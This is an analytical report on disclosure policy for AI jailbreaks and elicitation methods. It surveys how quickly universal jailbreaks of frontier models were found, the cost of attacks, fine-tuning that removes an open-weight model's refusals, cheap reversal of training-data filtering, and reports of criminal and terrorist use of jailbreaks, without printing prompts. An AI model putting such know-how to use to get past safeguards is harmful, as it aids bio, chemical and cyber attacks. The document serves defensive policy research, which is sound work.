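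Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in that an attacker doesn't need the tester's prompt, only one that works as well. How much a published method helps attackers therefore depends on how quickly they can find any adequate jailbreak of the model themselves. CNAS and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests from the non-profit FAR.AI, report how hard various searches for jailbreaks were.

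| Target | Result of the search | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defences, January 2026 | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | CNAS |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours | CNAS |
| Fable 5, before release | The same institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days | CNAS |
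| Grok 4.5 | $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 in cyber alone | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak, with an estimated cost of more than $14,000 if one exists | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

The formula can turn such results into rough success rates per hour of searching. If each hour of work has a constant chance λ of success, 1,700 hours without success imply, with 95% confidence, that λ is at most about 0.0018, or one success per 570 hours. An attacker who searched for 160 hours a month would then have at most a 25% chance of success each month. For GPT-5.5, a single success in six hours suggests that the same attacker would almost certainly succeed in the first week. Both estimates assume an attacker as skilled as the testers, and the second is based on only one success.

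The rate can also rise suddenly. CNAS says an automated search technique that the British institute developed in February 2026 made jailbreaks of closed models much easier to find. An embargo that seemed safe in January could therefore have been too long by March.

A published prompt adds little to what attackers can already do to a poorly protected model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of ordinary web searches. Publishing one more prompt for a model like Grok 4.5 might save an attacker $58 and some effort.

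Publishing a universal jailbreak for a model like Fable 5 would help attackers much more. It could save an attacker more than $14,000, and some attackers would never have found it however much they spent. The argument that jailbreaks are too easy to find for secrecy to matter is therefore right for some models but probably wrong for the best protected ones. Developers have the most reason to build strong safeguards around their most dangerous models, so the argument for publication is weakest for the models where a mistaken decision to publish would do the most harm.

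Even the better protected models may be weaker than these tests suggest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the leaderboard tests had found none. The estimated $14,000 is also a small sum for a government or a successful criminal group.

These searches measure how hard it is to find one jailbreak, not how often two people find the same one. Reports from the time of the Fable 5 suspension suggest some overlap but don't measure it either. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model within days of its release, but it doesn't establish that they used the same technique. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, announced that it already had eleven jailbreaks when Amazon's made headlines. That count doesn't show how many of the same methods attackers had.

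Contest organisers could use duplicate submissions to estimate how quickly methods are rediscovered. Suppose two teams work separately for a month, one finds 20 methods, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has rediscovered 30% of the first team's methods, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.36 per method per month for a single competing team. The overlap also gives an estimate of 50 methods in total (20 × 15 / 6). If the lists hardly overlap, there are probably many more methods still to find, and each one is likely to stay secret for longer.

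Competition entrants often start from the same public tricks, so they find the obvious methods repeatedly. An overall estimate of how often entrants rediscover methods would therefore be too high for unusual methods, for which secrecy matters most. Organisers would also have to decide when two prompts count as the same method, since a small change in wording can hide a shared technique.

### Whether attackers can use the output

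A jailbreak that gives an attacker information available nowhere else is still harmless if the attacker can't act on it. The obstacles to acting on it differ between biology, chemistry and cyber.

In biology, an attacker has to succeed at laboratory work as well as planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from genetic material.

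Only about four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

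The models of mid-2025 did not enable many novices to do difficult virology. However, only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The interval for the effect runs from a reduction of a quarter to more than a doubling. The trial also compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it did not test what a jailbreak adds for someone who already has the model and is getting refusals.

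The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which far exceeded the expert baseline in SecureBio's virology test, may well give better advice to a novice whose experiment has failed. But models were already doing well on written biology tests when Hong and colleagues began their trial, and this did not lead to many successful experiments. Higher test scores are therefore a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but they are weak evidence of what it would find.

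Unlike novices, trained biologists can already do much of the laboratory work, but they may lack a specific idea or design that a model could supply. A trial of novices can't measure that benefit. Publishing a dangerous elicited output could likewise help a skilled attacker considerably, even if nearly everyone else who read it couldn't use it.

Chemical weapons present some of the same practical obstacles. An attacker has to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, and find a way to spread it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had trained chemists and its own production plant, but the sarin it used was impure. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear, step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. This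 was a serious failure of the safeguards, but a jailbreak report can't establish whether a reader of those instructions could have produced the weapon.

Attackers with materials and experience may need only advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members to jailbreak models for help with troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. An armed group that already makes bombs can test a model's suggestions, correct the mistakes and try again. The reports suggest that at least one terrorist group finds jailbreaks useful enough to teach, though they don't establish that the answers made its attacks more effective. A group with a training programme could also spread a newly published prompt quickly.

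Cyberattacks have the fewest practical obstacles, because the model's output is often software that runs on an ordinary computer. An attacker can try an exploit immediately and, if it fails, ask the model to correct it, so a wrong answer is a much smaller setback than in a laboratory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

A model that can run tools may also carry out the attack itself. CNAS therefore wants reviewers to record whether a jailbreak keeps working through a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. A jailbreak that lasts through an extended task helps a novice much more, because the model can do work that would otherwise need an expert. The Forum's framework similarly gives its highest deployment score to jailbreaks that let a novice automate an attack.

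A biological jailbreak can be as dangerous to publish as a cyber jailbreak that is much more likely to lead to a successful attack. Suppose attackers have a 26% chance of finding each method without publication. If the cyber method raises an attacker's chance of success from 30% to 40%, publishing it adds 0.74 × 10, or 7.4, percentage points. If the biological method raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, publishing it adds 0.0074 points, a thousandth as much. The expected added harm is the same if a successful biological attack would be a thousand times as destructive, which is plausible for an epidemic compared with most cyber intrusions.

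Cyber outputs also tend to lose their value sooner than biological ones. Once defenders patch a vulnerability, an exploit for it works only against people who have not installed the patch, whereas a working design for a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades. A jailbreak prompt can stay useful longer than any exploit it produces, because an attacker can keep using it to look for new vulnerabilities until the prompt stops working.

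## Can the weakness be repaired before the method becomes public?

An embargo on a jailbreak is useful if the developer can make the jailbreak stop working before the embargo ends. Otherwise, attackers get the same working method a few months later. Whether a repair is possible, and how long it takes, depends mostly on who runs the model and whether the method exploits a fault at all.

### Jailbreaks of a hosted model

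A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train the model to refuse, or retrain the filter that checks requests before they reach the model. Retraining the filter should usually be quicker, because the filter is much smaller and the model's other behaviour stays the same.

Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks, since fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote Google's statement, counter that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

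*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of this kind, giving the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote many variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The most successful method used these variations, together with harmless queries, to retrain a filter. Attacks using the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using modified strategies that the defender had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

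When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still got through, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variations. A developer can therefore improve a filter considerably with a single report, provided that the report includes a working prompt.

But if each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 53 attempts. The developer could make this harder by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. Even so, Peng and colleagues warn that a rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer has time to notice and intervene.

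Google and its critics may be talking about different repairs. Peng and colleagues themselves call general resistance to jailbreaks an unsolved problem, and they note that people have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. Blocking one technique is a much smaller job, and the only one a developer has to finish while that technique is under embargo. Google's argument is a good reason to expect more jailbreaks, but it does little to justify having no proper way to receive reports about them.

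The experiment measured how many examples a defender needs, not how many days the work takes. It also used models from 2024 and attacks that were already well known. A real developer also has to confirm the report, check that the new filter does not block too many ordinary customers, and then install it.

Outsiders can seldom tell how long a repair takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers set their own timetables and do not promise to act on a report. They want an independent body to publish the average repair time for each model. Anthropic had a retrained filter ready when Fable 5 returned, less than three weeks after the government's order, but it had an unusually strong reason to hurry because its best public model was offline. By contrast, when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, he received only an automated reply.

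On this limited evidence, 30 to 60 days looks like enough time for a developer to block one technique on a hosted model. The deadline is mainly meant to make the developer start on a fix. Publishing the exact prompt at the deadline is riskier than publishing the class of method, because attackers could modify the prompt, and the filter in the experiment was less reliable against modified attacks. A tester could reasonably hold the prompt back until the developer retires the model.

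### Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models

When the same prompt works on several companies' models, each company has to make its own repair. If four companies each have an independent 80% chance of finishing within 60 days, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An embargo that lasts until everyone has finished will last as long as the slowest repair. Ending it after the first repair removes its protection from the other three companies' customers and from anyone an attacker might harm with those companies' models.

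The tester may also be unable to tell every affected developer. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks do not clearly allow an entrant to report the same jailbreak to a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this.

A tester who is free to report may still have nowhere to send the report. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools inside Google's product, they could complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it. If the deadline runs from the day a developer receives a usable report, it may never start for some of these companies.

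Once a second developer has the prompt, it should be able to repair the weakness fairly quickly, because one example was enough to retrain a filter in the *Rapid Response* experiment. The first developer could save it more time by sharing the variations of the prompt generated for the first developer's own filter. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could share such data under an existing agreement. Each developer would still have to test the retrained filter on its own model, since a filter that works for one model may miss the same attack on another.

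A jailbreak that affects several hosted models should probably have a single publication date, counted from when the last developer was notified. A developer that is making progress on a fix could get a short extension, but one that has ignored the report should not. If the unresponsive developer's model is still vulnerable on that date, the tester can publish how long the company has had the report without publishing the prompt. This puts some pressure on the company but also tells attackers which model to try, so the tester should be more reluctant to do it if other jailbreaks for that model are easy to find.

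### Fine-tuning recipes for open-weight models

A developer can't repair an open-weight model after releasing it. The developer can improve the next version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using the same elicitation method on it. Repairs therefore have to come before release, and the developer needs to know by then what an attacker could do with the weights.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, and then to perform better in biology and in hacking exercises. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero,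 and it kept its general abilities.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the rest. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, but on most of the biology tests another open model already scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models.

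The extra training improved scores on professional-level hacking exercises by less than the margin of error, and every model failed all the exercises on simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in biology, chemistry or cyber.

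METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests and made 17 recommendations about the method, but OpenAI had asked only for changes to the tests that it could make within 14 business days. If the tests had shown a serious danger, fixing it could have taken much longer, and OpenAI would have had to postpone the release.

One repair is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained this way withstood a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. A developer can't add this protection in the last few weeks before the method becomes public, because it has to retrain the model from scratch.

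Later work suggests that the protection is also cheap to remove. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. The larger filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even with the largest model. The team estimates that reversing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data.

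These tests measured how well a model predicts features of viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm. Overcoming the filtering also took more resources in larger models, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger ones.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability. For some tasks the team did not need to fine-tune the model, because its internal state already held useful information about viruses.

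Everyone who does such research has to decide how much of the attack to publish, and the five projects made different choices. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines how a language model's defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as an attacker keeps training. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) describes a tool for measuring how firmly a model refuses dangerous biological requests. An attacker could also use the tool to find wording that gets past the refusals.

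| Work | What it made public | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Test results and a general description of the training | The fine-tuned models and the detailed procedure |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Results and, by their own account, all the information needed to reproduce them | The models, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code |
| Wei and colleagues | Results, method and a link to code | Nothing that they mention |
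| *A Few Steps Further* | Overall scores for harmfulness and ability | Harmful outputs, and both the defended and the attacked models |
| *BioRefusalAudit* | Findings about how models behave, and the tool under a licence that forbids harmful use | The most sensitive material, except to people who sign a declaration |

Keeping a fine-tuned model secret is useful roughly in proportion to the money and work an attacker would need to reproduce it. Releasing OpenAI's most dangerous version of gpt-oss could have saved someone a great deal of money and months of expert work. Releasing the restored protein models would have saved them less than $80 and the need to know how to do the training. Maiwald and colleagues mention that some people may still lack that skill for language models, and those people are the most likely to benefit from a ready-made file.

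Maiwald and colleagues accept that their conclusion could itself be an information hazard, but they published it to show the need for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data, and to encourage work on stronger ones. That seems right, because a developer that doesn't know how easily someone can undo its filtering may release a model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers. Wei and colleagues published more. They argued that all their data and code were already public and that the restored ability was still modest. The second reason is stronger, but someone would need to check that it still holds for every new model. Even when the data and code are public, putting them together in a working order can save an attacker time.

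Wallace and colleagues thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because they gave only a high-level account. But their paper also reports several techniques that gained little or nothing, which can help both other testers and attackers avoid wasting time on them.

The deadline for an open-weight model is therefore its release date. A tester who has a recipe before then should give it to the developer early enough to affect the decision to release. After release, a 60-day embargo on the recipe achieves almost nothing, which is presumably why Transluce makes an exception for systems that nobody can patch. *BioRefusalAudit* recommends telling the developer before publishing any new way to switch off a model's refusals. Telling the developer is worthwhile if they are working on a successor, but it does not protect copies already in circulation.

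The holder of a recipe could instead keep it secret only until newer open models can do the same things without it. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a high level of risk without any one of them making a big difference. Under this rule, recipes would become public one after another as the risk grew, so the holder should also consider whether the ability is dangerous in absolute terms.

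### Methods that only improve performance

Some methods improve a model's performance by giving it tools, a planning procedure or more attempts. They don't exploit a fault, so there is nothing to repair. The developer of a hosted model can still monitor for dangerous uses of the method or limit the most capable version to vetted customers, but nobody can do either for an open-weight model.

The size of the improvement varies widely. Petrov and Volkov's team more than doubled GPT-4o's score on hacking exercises, but when Wallace and colleagues tried several extra techniques on gpt-oss, none improved its hacking scores by more than four percentage points. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. Some of the difference may be because gpt-oss had already been trained to use tools, which left less room for further improvement.

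More attempts help an attacker only in some situations. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. This could be practical for a well-funded group looking for flaws in open-source code on its own computers, but it would probably deter someone who had to break into a live system without being noticed.

A tester with a method like this should first find out how much it adds to what current models can do. If it adds very little, an embargo only delays useful research. If it adds a lot, a fixed deadline is hard to justify, because no developer is working on a repair and the method will be just as dangerous when the embargo ends. The tester then has to withhold the method, publish it and accept the risk, or hope that someone outside the AI company can reduce the harm.

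### Buying time for outside defences

Supporters of an embargo can reply that a delay helps even if nobody can change the model. DNA companies could improve their screening, software maintainers could patch their code, and health agencies could prepare for an outbreak. Wallace and colleagues also expect that continued open releases will require more investment in making society resilient to biological and cyber threats.

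An embargo helps in this way only if the people building the defence know about the method while it is secret. Suppose a published method causes 10 units of harm a month until an outside defence is ready, and 2 units a month afterwards because the defence is incomplete. The defence takes 12 months to build. With these invented numbers, the total harm over three years is:

*Publish at once:* 12 × 10 + 24 × 2 = 168

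*Wait 12 months, and tell the defenders at the start:* 24 × 2 = 48

*Wait 12 months, and tell nobody:* 12 × 10 + 12 × 2 = 144

If the defenders hear about the method only when everyone else does, nearly all the harm still happens, but a year later. The calculation also assumes that no attacker finds the method during the embargo, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of both delays.

The work on DNA screening is the best example of a useful delay, because the software companies had a fix before the findings appeared. Only a few companies had to act, and they could measure their progress by counting how many of the dangerous designs their software caught.

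That example does not apply to every biological method. DNA screening can stop someone who orders a dangerous sequence, but it does not stop a model from helping an attacker with material they already have, and it does not protect against chemical weapons.

Another possible defence is to control the data an attacker would need for fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this, because their models relied on data from a particular family of viruses and could not easily compensate by learning from others. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on some species did help with closely related ones, so controls would have to cover whole groups of viruses. But most of the relevant data is already public, and an embargo on the method can't change that. Controls are more promising for unpublished data.

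Software patching is harder to organise than DNA screening because so many people have to do it. If a method makes a model much better at finding vulnerabilities, whoever has the method can use it to check important software and report the results privately to the maintainers, who can fix the vulnerabilities without knowing the method. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners for defensive work.

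It is hard to know when defenders have had enough time. Anthropic's record shows about one known patch for every eight bugs reported. Even allowing for bugs reported too recently to have been patched, this suggests that an embargo of a month or two would end long before the patching was finished. Each patch also protects only the people who install it, and the same method may find new bugs in the next version of the software.

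An embargo that waits for outside defences to improve should therefore depend on something a third party can measure. For DNA screening, this could be the share of dangerous designs that each widely used tool catches. For software, it could be the share of serious bugs, across an agreed list of programs, that have patches in use. A review date would still be useful in case progress stops. General resilience to epidemics or cyberattacks has no such measure, and a holder who promises to publish once society is ready may never have to.

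## Can a result be trusted when the method is withheld?

If a method stays secret for years, other people cannot use it in their tests during that time. An elicitation contest is meant to show whether earlier testing was thorough enough. If it was not, the next evaluator needs the winner's method to avoid missing the same ability.

### What the next evaluator misses

Suppose a developer tests its model on a set of dangerous tasks and measures a 20% success rate. A contest winner then gets the same model to 60%, and the organiser announces the score but keeps the method secret. A second developer uses the first developer's published test on a new model that is somewhat better at these tasks.

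| | First model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | 20% | 30% |
| Winner's method | 60% | 70%, but nobody runs this test |

If both companies require stronger safeguards whenever a model scores above 50%, only the first will add them. The new model is more capable on either test, but anyone who compares the best public score for each model will see 60% for the old one and 30% for the new one, and may conclude that the new model is half as dangerous.

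The 70% figure assumes that the method adds 40 percentage points to both models' scores. If it tripled both scores instead, the new model would reach 90%, and if it did not work on the new model, the score would stay at 30%. An evaluator who knows only the winner's score has good reason to leave a wide safety margin but can't tell how wide it should be.

The company that ran the contest can avoid this mistake because it can use the method on its next model. Withholding the method hurts other developers, government institutes and independent evaluators, who can't test with it. Under the 2025 terms of OpenAI's bio bounty, a winner who also tested models for another company would presumably have to leave the winning prompt out of those tests.

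### How researchers withhold their methods

Researchers who study attacks on language models often publish papers without the code. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024, found by keyword search in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. The papers present attacks or defences involving misleading inputs, backdoors in models, or the recovery of private data. Lent and colleagues looked for each paper's code, checked whether the links worked, and classed 36% of the papers as functionally closed-source.

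That figure includes code missing for any reason, so it does not show how many teams withheld code for safety. Many of the attacked models were also old or small. But the secrecy does not seem to have followed any orderly process. None of the 80 papers stated that its authors had told a developer about the weakness before publication, and about half did not discuss ethics at all.

Lent and colleagues argue that missing code puts defenders at a disadvantage. A defender with many other duties has to rebuild the attack from the paper before testing a system against it, and a criminal may attack in the meantime. But a criminal without the code has to rebuild the attack too, so the argument depends on criminals doing this faster, which the survey did not measure.

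*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withheld material more deliberately. It used one language model to attack three commercial ones in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley released the code, logs and scores, but not the exact prompts or the descriptions of two of the five objectives. Other researchers can request the withheld material.

Readers can use the logs to correct one error without seeing any prompts. The attacking model refused to write an attack three times, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each refusal used up a round without testing Gemini, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. Readers can allow for the lost rounds, but they can't tell whether the other prompts were any good. They also can't learn much from the success rates, because there was only one conversation for each combination of objective and model.

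### Reproduction by a trusted third party

A contest organiser could give the winner's prompt to a government institute or an independent laboratory, which would run it on the same version of the model with new questions and publish the score. If 12 of 20 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. That would show that the developer's 20% was too low, but it would not confirm the winner's 60% with any precision.

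A successful reproduction proves that the method works on that model, but not that it works on other models or that the questions measure real danger. The public still has to trust the laboratory.

Anthropic uses this kind of check for software flaws that its models find. It has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce findings and rate their severity. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic calls that rate only one proxy for impact, partly because it includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the same independent check.

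A flaw's severity is harder to agree on than its existence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined an Anthropic model announced that April. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. About five months later, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

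The two comparisons cover different sets of flaws, and maintainers may play down faults in their own work. But they also know which parts of the software an attacker can reach. A similar problem could arise in a biology contest if the laboratory had no specialists to judge the answers.

### Audits with access to confidential material

An auditor can examine the tests that failed or went unreported as well as the one that succeeded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts regularly audit the leading AI companies. The auditors would see confidential records and systems, interview staff, and publish their conclusions. A few of the auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

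In the invented example, an auditor who knew the winner's method could report, without describing the method, that the second developer had not tried it. Unlike someone who only reproduced one successful attempt, an auditor could also discover that the published report omitted a test that had produced a worrying result.

An audit proves less the more the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that current practice had reached only the lowest. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. Such an audit can catch a careless omission, but it might well miss something the company deliberately hid.

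An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state their assumptions and treat a conclusion as expired when any assumption no longer holds. If an auditor accepted in March that a model lacked an ability, and contestants elicited it in June, the March conclusion should lapse even if the model had not changed.

### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A tester can use a cryptographic hash function to prove possession of a document without showing it to anyone. The function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

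The tester records the prompt, the model version and the results in a file and publishes only the file's hash. When the embargo ends, the tester publishes the file. Anyone can then compute its hash and compare it with the one published earlier. If they match, the tester has not altered the file.

The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and test each guess. If the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could find the score by hashing all 101 possibilities.

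When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so Anthropic could not safely describe the rest. Carlini and colleagues instead published 15 hashes of reports and working demonstrations, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

The company has since set up a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a document with details such as the software project, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The document contains a separate hash of the demonstration exploit, so Anthropic can publish the document without releasing the exploit. A contest organiser could likewise publish an account of the winning attempt with only a hash of the prompt.

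A hash proves very little about a file's contents until someone opens the file. Carlini and colleagues admit that their files "could be empty". The dates in the ledger are not proof either, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saw the hash.

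A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of ten files, each with a different score, then open only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger offers some protection because the company never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the files that stay closed. When Garrity checked, the ledger had 245 withdrawn entries and 202 marked as fixed. An entry can be withdrawn for innocent reasons, for instance because the flaw was already known or because someone edited the details, which produces a new hash. But if Anthropic never opens the file, outsiders can't check the reason.

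A hash can't show that a jailbreak worked if the developer has since changed or retired the model. A third party could solve this by reproducing the result during the embargo and publishing the hash of the exact file it tested. The public gains much less from a hash when the file is held in custody, because the holder may never release it.

### Harmless stand-in tasks

A tester can also try the method on a harmless task that requires similar skills and publish that result. Carlini and colleagues used software flaws that already had patches in place of the ones they had to keep secret. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so neither figure measures success against an ordinary user's computer.

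The difference between the two models is large, but a model may have learned about a patched flaw from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published instructions. Finding a previously unknown flaw is better evidence of ability, but a responsible tester has to keep such a result secret at first.

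In biology, the stand-in might be a task involving a harmless microbe. Someone has to see both results to know whether success at this task predicts success with a dangerous microbe, so a stand-in may still require a trusted third party. Using a stand-in also keeps only the dangerous output secret. If the tester publishes the prompt that worked on the harmless microbe, an attacker can try it on a pathogen.

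### Reports of effort and type of method

Testers can say how long they searched, what it cost and roughly what they tried, without giving the exact method. Carlini and colleagues outline their set-up and report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A contest winner who reported only the cost of the successful attempt would make the method look much cheaper to discover than it was.

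These figures help readers judge how much effort the testers made, but not how effective it was. In Palisade's competition, the hours spent did not predict success well. In early trials for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. A tester who relied on it could report a thousand attempts when only about 150 had reached the target model. A report on effort should therefore count only the attempts that reached the target model.

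### Claims of ability and claims of inability

One working example is enough to confirm an ability, but a claim of inability is only as credible as the methods the testers used.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test wrongly reports the ability in 5% of models that lack it. Suppose also that the test detects the ability in 90% of models that have it when testers use the contest winner's method, but in only 30% when they don't.

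| | Chance that the model has the ability after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Test with the winner's method | 95% | 10% |
| Test without it | 86% | 42% |

A positive result is convincing whether or not the test included the winner's method, but a negative result is reassuring only if it did. A reader who doesn't know which methods the testers used can't tell whether the winner's was among them.

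The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, includes the claim that the system lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the test details to assess that claim, and these experts expect the details to be less hazardous because the tests checked for the ability and didn't find it. If the tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

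The need for outside review is a good reason for openness, but methods that failed to elicit a hazardous capability are not always safe to publish. If the developer is wrong that the model lacks the capability, an attacker can start from the published methods and continue the search. Even if the developer is right, a method that fails on a weak model may work on a stronger one a year later. Developers may therefore need to share the most powerful methods only with an auditor, even when those methods have produced nothing dangerous.

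The argument for openness also applies better to a model's underlying ability than to its safeguards. The claim that nobody can jailbreak a developer's model is also a claim of inability, but the model behind the filters may be extremely dangerous. A full account of how the filters work and which attacks came closest to succeeding would help people get past them. A confidential audit suits this kind of claim better.

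Claims of ability also need checking, because a developer may profit from being known for the most powerful model. Tom's Hardware called Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview a sales pitch and objected that the estimate of thousands of severe flaws rested on just 198 manual reviews. Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* noted that in Anthropic's own documentation for the model, a success rate of 72.4% fell to 4.4% without the two most exploitable bugs. The outside firms' later confirmations make it hard to dismiss the ability of Anthropic's models altogether. But the drop is a good reason to doubt that the 72.4% applied to software flaws in general, and the critic could point it out only because Anthropic had published the breakdown.

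A single verified example is enough to show that a model can do something, but not how often it succeeds or how far it surpasses other models. A developer making those further claims should also publish the number of attempts, the failures and the range of tasks, which it can often do without revealing the prompts.

Wrongly claiming that a model lacks an ability is usually the more dangerous mistake, because a developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. But exaggerating an ability can also do harm. The suspension of Fable 5 is an example, if Anthropic was right about Amazon's jailbreak.

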